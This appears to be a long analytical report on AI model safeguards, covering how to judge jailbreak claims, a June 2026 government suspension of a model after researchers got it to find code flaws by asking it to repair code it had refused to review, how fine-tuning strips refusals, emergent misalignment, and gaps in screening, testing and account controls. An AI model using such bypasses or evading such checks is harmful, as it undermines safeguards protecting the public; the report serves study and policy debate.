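Many jailbreakers post their results on X, partly because the official channels wouldn't let them publish. Within days of a major model's release, someone will probably announce that they have broken it. The claim may well be true, but it is almost no evidence of how good the safeguards are. Suppose 5,000 people each try ten prompts on the first day. If 0.3% of attempts succeed, as they did against the hardest model to break in Gray Swan's November contest, they would get about 150 breaks.

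The four axes help sort these claims. A public post that includes the method gets the full score for discoverability, but it usually doesn't give enough information to score the other three. A screenshot of one alarming answer doesn't show the method's breadth or how much work the user did. Capability gain is the hardest to judge from outside, because an answer about nerve agents may look frightening but be wrong or contain only textbook information.

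The answer shown in a post about Fable 5 may also have come from its fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, in which case the post is not evidence that anyone has reached Fable 5's own abilities.

A jailbreak claim is worth taking seriously if other people can reproduce it with requests they choose and an expert confirms that the answers go beyond what older tools and open-weight models provide. AISI's results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 come much closer to this standard than most posts on X, because its testers used a large set of requests or checked performance on hacking tests.

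A lack of public jailbreak claims is weak evidence that safeguards are holding. Researchers in bounty programs may not be free to speak, and a criminal with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret. Providers probably fix public jailbreaks soonest, because their staff can also see posts on X. Secret jailbreaks last longer and account for more of the time that a model is exposed.

A jailbreak can also have large consequences without being universal. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, an alleged jailbreak that worked only on a narrow range of hacking requests led the US government to shut off access to Fable 5 days after its launch. Officials and developers had no agreed way at the time to judge how serious the jailbreak was, they write.

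## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Three days after Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on sale, the US government ordered the company to keep it from foreign nationals everywhere, because Amazon's researchers had got past one of the model's safeguards. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time Washington had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in public use. The officials' concern was reasonable in principle, since a jailbreak can spread a capability while the weights stay secret, but the evidence that this one did so is weak.

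### The executive order of June 2

A week before the launch, President Trump signed an executive order on how the government would examine powerful models before their release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had changed the administration's approach to AI, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

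Those 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its other trusted partners, so the public may wait even longer. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, using classified tests of hacking ability. The government and the developer then choose together who gets early access. Trump also told agencies to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate how software flaws are found and fixes distributed.

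Participation was voluntary, and one clause barred agencies from using that part of the order to require licences. Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme, so it did not yet exist when Fable 5 launched.

### From launch to shutdown, June 9 to 12

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less guarded Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. It had told the US government about the launch several times and heard no objection, a person close to the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private groups had helped test the safeguards beforehand. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

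Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and resells its models, so it was acting against its commercial interest. It is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked for Amazon's opinion of the model.

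On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to the company, they called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered foreign nationals in the country, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Americans could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality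 in real time, so it switched both off for everyone and kept selling its other models.

Nationality is a poor guide to a user's intent. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept an account while a Canadian hospital lost one.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and described it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave three Claude models programs with publicly known flaws and programs with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it repaired the code when the researchers asked it to do that instead. They then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, working by hand and in several steps.

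Anthropic adds that in one case Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which Moussouris doesn't mention. Even the repairs could help an attacker. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same method to look for weaknesses in other people's software.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model tested, including Kimi K2.7 and the much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration.

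The comparison suggests that the jailbreak gave little or no uplift on the tasks in Amazon's report, since anyone with suitable hardware could get the same help from Kimi K2.7. The protective lag had already ended for those tasks, so nothing Anthropic did to Fable 5 could have extended it.

However, the comparison covers only the technique's results in Amazon's tests, where the flaws were known or planted. It doesn't show what would happen if an attacker gave Fable 5 a program with a flaw too subtle for weaker models to find. If Fable 5 repaired the flaw, the attacker could use the repair to locate it, and might then get a less guarded model to write the attack. Ament and colleagues later used GLM-5.3 in a similar way to build attacks from Mozilla's published fixes.

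The blogger thezvi argues in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that an attacker who has to work backwards from a repair gets no meaningful uplift over Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. This argument is convincing for flaws those models can find themselves, but less so for harder ones. A better test would use the technique on difficult, unfamiliar programs and compare Fable 5's results with those of weaker models and of Mythos 5. Anthropic's conclusion that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos would be much stronger if such a comparison supported it.

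### The government, Anthropic and the security researchers

Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the fullest public defence. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that let people use a cyberweapon must be serious, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

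Officials reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too. That inference is sensible, but it doesn't establish how much the adversaries would gain. Semafor also reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though Semafor could not say what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak. If the suspicion was well founded, officials had a much stronger case than the one they made in public.

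There is also a reasonable argument for acting before the facts were clear, because nobody outside Anthropic and Amazon could easily have known that Friday how far the technique went, and a company can restore a service if the concern proves unfounded. This argument supports a pause of a few days better than one of nearly three weeks.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This makes the order harder to justify, although strong safeguards can still have a gap.

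Anthropic objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop every frontier developer from releasing new ones. Testers break safeguards so often that this objection is hard to dispute. Officials replied that they did not consider other models a comparable threat because none exceeded Mythos's ability. On that view, the same jailbreak matters more on a stronger model, but only if it gives access to the model's extra ability. Soon afterwards, Anthropic and its partners began drafting their severity scale to help settle such disputes. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to create a transparent process for doing so.

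More than 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that other models could do the work in Amazon's report. Moussouris, who signed the letter, acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quoted two critics who thought the letter went too far. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said its statements contradicted one another. Davi Ottenheimer, who opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat.

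The test results partly support the critics. Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that the AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. The signatories' narrower claim, that this jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, is better supported.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

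The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the order's legal basis is doubtful. For access by a foreign national inside the United States to count as an export, the rules require a "release" of technology or source code. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and reads an answer but never sees the weights. The department could reply that a user who collects enough answers can train another model on them. But the same rules exclude the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23.

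If courts decide that only weights count as technology, these export rules will stop a developer from sending weights abroad but not from selling foreign customers access to the model, which would leave a large gap in the controls. If access also counts, the government could require a licence for almost any foreign customer of a frontier model, giving officials power over an entire export industry.

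### Partial approval and return, June 26 to July 1

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, the less guarded model, to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, while Fable 5 remained suspended. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known customers more than they trusted classifiers to screen the public.

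That day OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6, whose release the government had asked it to stagger. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI complied but said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, which could identify the same flaws, so the classifier did very little to hinder an attacker on the tasks Amazon tried. It would be a greater hindrance for flaws that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 cannot.

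Moussouris had predicted in June that any fix would weaken the model for defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that the false alarms had proved her right, because defenders code and debug every day. Anthropic's description of the side effects supports her claim that the fix made the model less useful for defence, but without published false-alarm rates from before and after, nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

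Lutnick's terms required Anthropic to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic published its own, more detailed commitments:

- For models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers expanded early access to both the model and its safeguards.
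- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary standard for testing and security.

Early access can lengthen the protective lag, because testers can find a jailbreak and the developer can fix it before customers can exploit it. But the government had already helped test Fable 5 before launch. More testing would not have prevented the June dispute unless the two sides had also agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be to stop a release.

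The testing scheme remains formally voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the executive order. A person familiar with the matter had already told Axios that the June letter was "a de-facto licensing regime".

### What the shutdown stopped

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide within five hours of receiving the letter. Moonshot could not have done that with Kimi K2.7, whose weights were already on other people's computers. If somebody had found a universal jailbreak that gave access to Mythos's full hacking ability, such a fast shutdown could have prevented a great deal of damage. A shutdown cannot recall answers that users have already saved, but it stops them from getting more.

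The suspension also cut off every lawful user. Vetted defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5, according to Al Carns, a member of the UK Parliament. Attackers who wanted to do what Amazon's researchers had done could switch to another model.

If Fable 5's abilities take four months to reach open weights, the 19-day suspension also used up about a sixth of the time defenders had before open-weight models caught up. The delay would have been justified if it had kept a new capability from attackers, but nobody has shown publicly that the jailbreak gave them one.

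Several European politicians concluded that their countries depended too heavily on American AI companies. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that whoever controls infrastructure can shut it off. A hospital or ministry that fears another sudden shutdown has a good reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve, because nobody can withdraw it. If governments often withdraw closed models, they may therefore increase demand for open-weight ones.

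## What fine-tuning services do to safeguards

Amazon's researchers got past one of Fable 5's safeguards by changing what they asked. Fine-tuning services let customers change the model itself, which can weaken its refusals whether or not the customer wants that. Fine-tuning was once among the cheapest ways to remove a closed model's protections. It is now a slow route to frontier capability, mainly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear to keep their strongest models out of these services.

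### From a file of examples to an adapted model

Suppose an insurance company wants a model to answer customers' emails in its own style. Its staff write sample emails, pair each one with a good reply and upload the pairs in a file. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and recommends starting with 50, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning*.

Software then screens the file. If Microsoft's service finds harmful material, it rejects the data, tells the customer which kinds of harm it found, such as violence or self-harm, and doesn't charge for the job.

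Training makes the sample replies more likely. For each reply, the algorithm calculates how badly the model predicts it:

loss = −[log *p*(*t*₁) + log *p*(*t*₂) + … + log *p*(*t*ₙ)]

Here *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the tokens of the reply, and *p* is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the email and the reply's earlier tokens. The algorithm changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss and repeats this for every example, often going through the file several times.

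Google's service for reinforcement fine-tuning (a variant described below) trains an adapter, a small set of corrections to the model's weights, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. It uses a common method called LoRA. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two much smaller tables. A table *W* with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 16 million weights. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they hold 128,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. All customers can share the original weights, and the provider adds each customer's corrections when that customer sends a request, which avoids the expense of storing a complete new model for everyone.

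The provider tests the adapted model and, if it passes, lets the customer use it through the API. Training took about 15 minutes for a sample job in OpenAI's guide. An adapted model may cost more to use than the original, and Google charges 1.5 times as much.

Reinforcement fine-tuning needs no sample answers. The customer supplies prompts and a reward function, which is a program or another model that scores answers. The model being trained generates many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The method suits tasks where a good answer is easier to recognise than to write, such as hard mathematical problems.

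### Models that customers can fine-tune in late 2026

| Developer | Newest closed model open to fine-tuning | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through its own service | GPT-4.1 | Active existing customers, until January 2027 |
| OpenAI, through Microsoft | GPT-5 | Customers whom Microsoft approves |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google Cloud customers generally |
| Anthropic, through Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku | Amazon's cloud customers |

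None of these is its developer's strongest model. Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024 and was Anthropic's most compact model when AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced the service. It is still the only Anthropic model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027, but they can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models.

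OpenAI's fine-tuning service already offered few models. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, a customer complained that only versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were available, and OpenAI had announced in April that it would retire o4-mini in October. Tessl, a software company, links the closure to newer models needing less fine-tuning. If that is the main reason, OpenAI could reopen the service when customers want it again, regardless of what safety researchers have found.

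Microsoft still offers some fine-tuning. In February 2026 it extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o for current customers. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) reports that hundreds of these customers had already run trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of the two models. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 as a regular product, though customers need its approval.

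Google is expanding its fine-tuning services. In September it added reinforcement fine-tuning to its web console as a preview, although only Gemini 3.5 Flash supports it. On November 20 it made ordinary fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available, two days after it released the Gemini 4 Neon model for general use, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The November entries for Neon and the other Gemini 4 models list many features, but not fine-tuning.

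These restrictions affect the protective lag. The GPT-5 version that Microsoft's customers can fine-tune dates from August 2025, about nine months before the May announcement. That gap is longer than both Epoch AI's and CAISI's estimates of the open-weight lag, so an attacker who wanted GPT-5's general abilities without its refusals would probably have found an open-weight substitute first. A few customers could fine-tune GPT-5 sooner through Microsoft's private preview, but an unknown attacker would have struggled to join it.

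Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open weights misses the main weakness, because anyone with fine-tuning access can remove a model's safeguards and most commercial models offer that access. This argument was strong while providers sold fine-tuning for models near the frontier, but it is much weaker for the most capable models of late 2026.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

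A model refuses requests because its developer trained it to. A customer's fine-tuning later changes the same weights that refusal training changed, and the loss above includes no term for preserving refusals. The insurance company's file contains hundreds of questions with helpful answers and probably no refusals. Each training step makes the model slightly more likely to answer in the style of the file, and may also shift the weights that produced refusals.

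Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when the training data is harmless. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 model on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday questions and answers, and both models then gave more harmful responses on average. Lyu and colleagues got a similar result by training a Llama 2 model on school mathematics. When He and colleagues compared harmless examples, they concluded that lists, bullet points and mathematical formats did the most damage.

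Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative experiment on the cause in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, on 14,624 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly, using versions of those datasets without safety-related questions. They trained for five passes through the data and repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which sets chance events such as the order of the examples. They then gave every model 440 unsafe requests, on subjects from hate speech to financial crime, and had another AI model judge whether each answer substantially helped.

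Every model complied with many more unsafe requests after training, whichever dataset was used. To test whether the new content or the training process itself was responsible, the researchers kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but had the Meta model write the answers, then trained the model on those answers. Compliance with unsafe requests rose much less, and it fell after one pass through the Dolly questions. The damage therefore seems to come mostly from answers that differ from what the model would have written. That is a problem for customers, who pay for fine-tuning because they want different answers.

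The size of the effect varied a lot by chance. After four passes through Dolly, the Meta model complied with 73% or 82% of the unsafe requests depending on the random seed, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. The same adapted model also gave different scores when the researchers repeated the test. A company that tests its adapted model only once may get a score that makes it look safer than it is.

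These compliance rates don't directly measure danger. Fraser and colleagues also measured how toxic the answers to hate-speech requests were. After training, some of the Mistral model's answers were highly toxic, while the Meta model answered more often but its answers didn't become much more toxic. In one case the judge counted an essentially harmless answer as compliance. The models were tiny by frontier standards, at one billion and seven billion parameters, and a small model that stops refusing may still know little that would help a criminal. But the experiment shows how easily an honest company could weaken its chatbot's safeguards without noticing, since an insurer, for example, has no obvious reason to ask its chatbot about explosives.

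### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects far from the training data, which Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o almost never did so.

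The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, which shows that the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. A plausible explanation is that secretly sabotaging a customer's code is malicious, while providing insecure code for a class is not, and that training on the malicious examples reinforced a general tendency to act maliciously.

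Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals. The model fine-tuned on insecure code still refused many more harmful requests than a model deliberately trained to comply. A chatbot that volunteers bad advice but won't help with a crime is of little use to a criminal, but it can harm ordinary users of a product whose developer trained it on bad examples.

The result is also a problem for providers, because a filter that checks training files for violence and hate isn't designed to reject working code, and most companies' code contains some security flaws. But ordinary mistakes may not have the same effect as thousands of deliberately flawed examples.

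### Deliberate removal of refusals

Deliberate attackers can weaken a model's safeguards more than an insurer who does so by accident. Gomes recounts that Qi and colleagues compromised GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's protections with 340 examples. Both models were on sale at the time. In 2024 Bowen and colleagues found that even a small percentage of harmful examples in an otherwise harmless training file made models less safe.

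Providers added checks to their fine-tuning services, but *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that customers could still use leading developers' screened services to produce models that complied with almost any harmful request.

A fine-tuning job costs a few cents or dollars, so price deters nobody and providers have to rely on their checks. The 2025 result is strong evidence that those checks were inadequate at the time, but weaker evidence about the services sold in late 2026. Providers have had time to improve their screening, and OpenAI no longer lets a stranger open an account and start training.

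### Five defences and their gaps

**Screening the data** stops the crudest attacks, in which the customer uploads a file full of dangerous questions and answers. It cannot catch a file that weakens refusals without containing anything harmful, as the Alpaca and Dolly datasets did. A stricter filter would not help much, because a provider could not sell a fine-tuning service that banned ordinary questions and answers. Reinforcement fine-tuning is even harder to screen because the customer uploads no answers, so the provider has to work out from the reward function what the model will learn to do.

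**Mixing safety examples into the customer's data** addresses the accidental damage more directly. If the training file includes some dangerous requests with refusals, fine-tuning also trains the model to keep refusing them. This should work best for requests that resemble the added examples. If the provider adds too many, the model may start refusing harmless requests, such as an insurer's questions about fire damage. A customer who wants to remove refusals can also supply data that trains the model to comply.

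**Testing the adapted model** can detect damage to its safeguards regardless of the cause. OpenAI checks the model's behaviour in 13 categories, including violence, self-harm instructions and advice on illegal acts, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model for the same purpose. Such tests would probably catch a model that had stopped refusing harmful requests altogether.

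Safety tests of fine-tuned models are less reliable at detecting narrow changes. Suppose an adapted model misbehaves on one in 200 of the possible questions in a category, and the provider asks 100 of them at random. The chance of seeing no failures is about 61%, and a single failure might not exceed the threshold. None of OpenAI's 13 categories is specifically about hacking or biological weapons, so the test of illegal acts presumably has to cover both, as well as minor crimes such as shoplifting. When a model fails, OpenAI tells the customer which categories were responsible so that the customer can improve the training data. A dishonest customer can use the same information to adjust the next attempt.

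**Keeping classifiers outside the model** seems the most promising defence for a few very dangerous subjects. A separate classifier does not change when the customer trains the main model, so it can still block answers about chemical weapons after the model has lost its refusals. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, such classifiers prevented far more harmful answers than refusal training did. If a provider runs equally good classifiers around an adapted model, losing the refusals may make little difference in the subjects the classifiers cover.

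Those classifiers cover few subjects, though. If fine-tuning makes a model willing to write extortion letters, there may be no classifier to detect them. Fine-tuning may also make probes less accurate. Probes monitor a model's internal activations and need less compute than any other kind of monitor. A provider trains a probe on the original model's activations, which fine-tuning changes, so the provider would have to retest the probe for each customer. A classifier that reads only the text avoids this problem but needs more compute.

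**Limiting who may fine-tune** keeps out strangers. Microsoft's approval process for GPT-5 is probably a serious obstacle for a criminal without a convincing business, and OpenAI's rule about past use excludes anyone who opens an account just for the attack. But checking customers' intentions can't catch those who weaken a model's safeguards by accident. If an approved insurer puts a weakened model into a public chatbot, any visitor to its website can use that model without fine-tuning anything or getting the provider's approval.

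European law does little to close these gaps, according to Gomes. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification is significant, and removing refusals takes too little computing to qualify. This matters less for a closed model than for an open-weight one, because the original provider still runs the altered copy and can switch it off.

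### Whether fine-tuning adds dangerous skill

Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker only the capabilities the model already has. If fine-tuning could also add new dangerous skills, an attacker might be able to take an older model that a service still offers and make it as dangerous as a frontier model.

In 2025, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss model, OpenAI tested the model's risks by trying to make it as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which assumed an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and over a million dollars for computing, but without the resources to build such a model from scratch.

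The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly 0% while preserving its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on security competitions, where players break into practice systems.

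The biology results separate the two effects fairly well. On a test that requires long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to respond, and the fine-tuned version beat the human experts. A large part of that gain must have come from ending the refusals, because a model that refuses every question scores zero whatever its ability. The released model seldom refused in tests of practical laboratory problems, but the fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at debugging protocols, even though the team had trained it for that task.

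The fine-tuned gpt-oss was no better overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI was already selling and had rated below its "High" danger level in both biology and hacking. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's best open-weight model of the time. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add at most a little to the biological capabilities available in open weights.

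OpenAI was deciding whether to release gpt-oss, so it had an interest in a reassuring result. But it used its best training methods, and it reported that the model improved at biology as well as losing its refusals. A more serious limitation is that gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement training before the experiment, so it had less to gain than a model with less prior training might. OpenAI also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so its comparison understates what an attacker could have got from them.

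Some of the skill came from the people running the experiment. Wallace and colleagues note that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of the data. A novice can remove refusals with a small file, but teaching a model to troubleshoot virology takes someone who already understands the subject. I therefore expect fine-tuning to help novices mainly by removing refusals, while a well-funded group might also make the model somewhat more capable in the subject it cares about.

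An attacker no longer needs its own software to train a model with reinforcement learning, because Google and Microsoft now rent theirs to customers. But customers have to show the provider their prompts and reward functions, so it would be hard to disguise a plan to make a model better at producing pathogens as ordinary commercial work.

### Laboratory demonstrations and recorded misuse

The experiments in this section, all run by researchers, show that customers could cheaply use closed fine-tuning services to remove refusals in 2023 and 2024, and still could in 2025 despite the screening. The experiments do not measure how often criminals do this, and there is little public evidence of it.

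Criminals may well prefer other methods to fine-tuning services. A fine-tuning customer gives the provider payment details and a training file that could serve as evidence, and the provider can inspect and delete the resulting model. A jailbreak prompt leaves less evidence. People have also published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models, which are already fine-tuned and which no provider can monitor.

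However, the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that none exist. Only the provider sees what customers upload, and it may not publish what it finds. Accidental damage to safeguards would be even harder to spot in public records. If a fraudster gets help from an insurer's fine-tuned chatbot, the requests will appear in the provider's logs as coming from a legitimate business, and the insurer may never learn that its own training data weakened the chatbot's safeguards.

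## Accounts, identity checks and access for vetted users

Providers often can't tell from requests alone whether a customer is a security tester or a thief, so they also look at who is asking. They turn some customers away, monitor the rest, and give a vetted few a model that the public can't use. Ordinary account checks mostly stop people who make little effort to get around them. Vetted access can do more, because defenders can use a model before attackers can buy it. But the head start from Anthropic's Project Glasswing lasted only nine weeks, and unauthorised users gained access to the model on the first day.

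### What a provider learns from an account

| Control | What the provider sees | Whom it stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The customer's agreement to the rules | Firms that keep to their contracts | Criminals ignore it |
| Payment check | A card or bank account | People who want to stay anonymous | Somebody else pays |
| Identity check | A government document | People unwilling to give a name | Borrowed or stolen identities, front companies |
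| Country and ownership rules | Location and company records | Firms that need a lawful contract | Resold access, hidden owners |
| Rate limits | How much each account uses | Heavy users | Several accounts |
| Pattern detection | Requests over weeks or months | Clumsy or persistent misuse | Work that resembles an honest job |
| Account closure | The details on the closed account | People who can't easily get another | A new account in another name |

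Closing accounts works much better when new ones are hard to get. Suppose one jailbreak attempt in 100 succeeds, and the provider closes an account after five suspicious attempts. An attacker would need about 20 accounts. These cost almost nothing if each requires only an email address, but if each requires a different person's identity document, the attacker has to borrow or steal documents from 20 people.

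In April 2025, OpenAI began to require a government ID from organisations that wanted to use some of its models through the API. Each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, so someone with one ID would need more than four years to verify 20 organisations.

An identity check covers whoever signs up, but other people may use the account later. A verified company can build the model into a product for thousands of strangers. A thief with a verified customer's login looks like that customer, at least at first. A front company can pass the check because its papers are genuine.

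In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies are based. Until then, a Chinese group could buy access through a foreign subsidiary. A large firm with auditors will probably obey such a rule, but a firm that hides its owners may not get caught. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba in June 2026 of using Claude heavily despite the rule. Providers can look up who owns many companies, but Anthropic had no way to check individual users' nationality when the government ordered it to do so that month.

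Patterns across a customer's requests can help a provider interpret ones that are ambiguous on their own. A professional tester and a persistent attacker may both ask about break-ins, but their histories should differ. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), a flagged request to GPT-5.6 can lead the company to review the customer's other conversations.

Published enforcement figures are weak evidence of how well these measures work. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts since February 2024, or about two a month. A higher count could mean better detection or more misuse, and outsiders don't know how many networks the company missed.

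### Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. The company limited access to members of a new program, Project Glasswing, to give the software industry time to prepare. Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

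The program began with about 50 organisations. Apple, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation were among the launch partners, according to mythos.one, an unofficial site. On June 2 Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that they were chosen because, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got the model.

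The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. One partner bank used the model to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

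Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22, 45 days after the launch, most of the flaws it had found in them still needed to be checked or fixed.

| Stage | Flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Serious, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Genuine | 1,587 |
| Genuine and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious and reported to the projects | 530 |
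| Reported and fixed | 75 |

(The 530 include some that only the model had rated as serious.)

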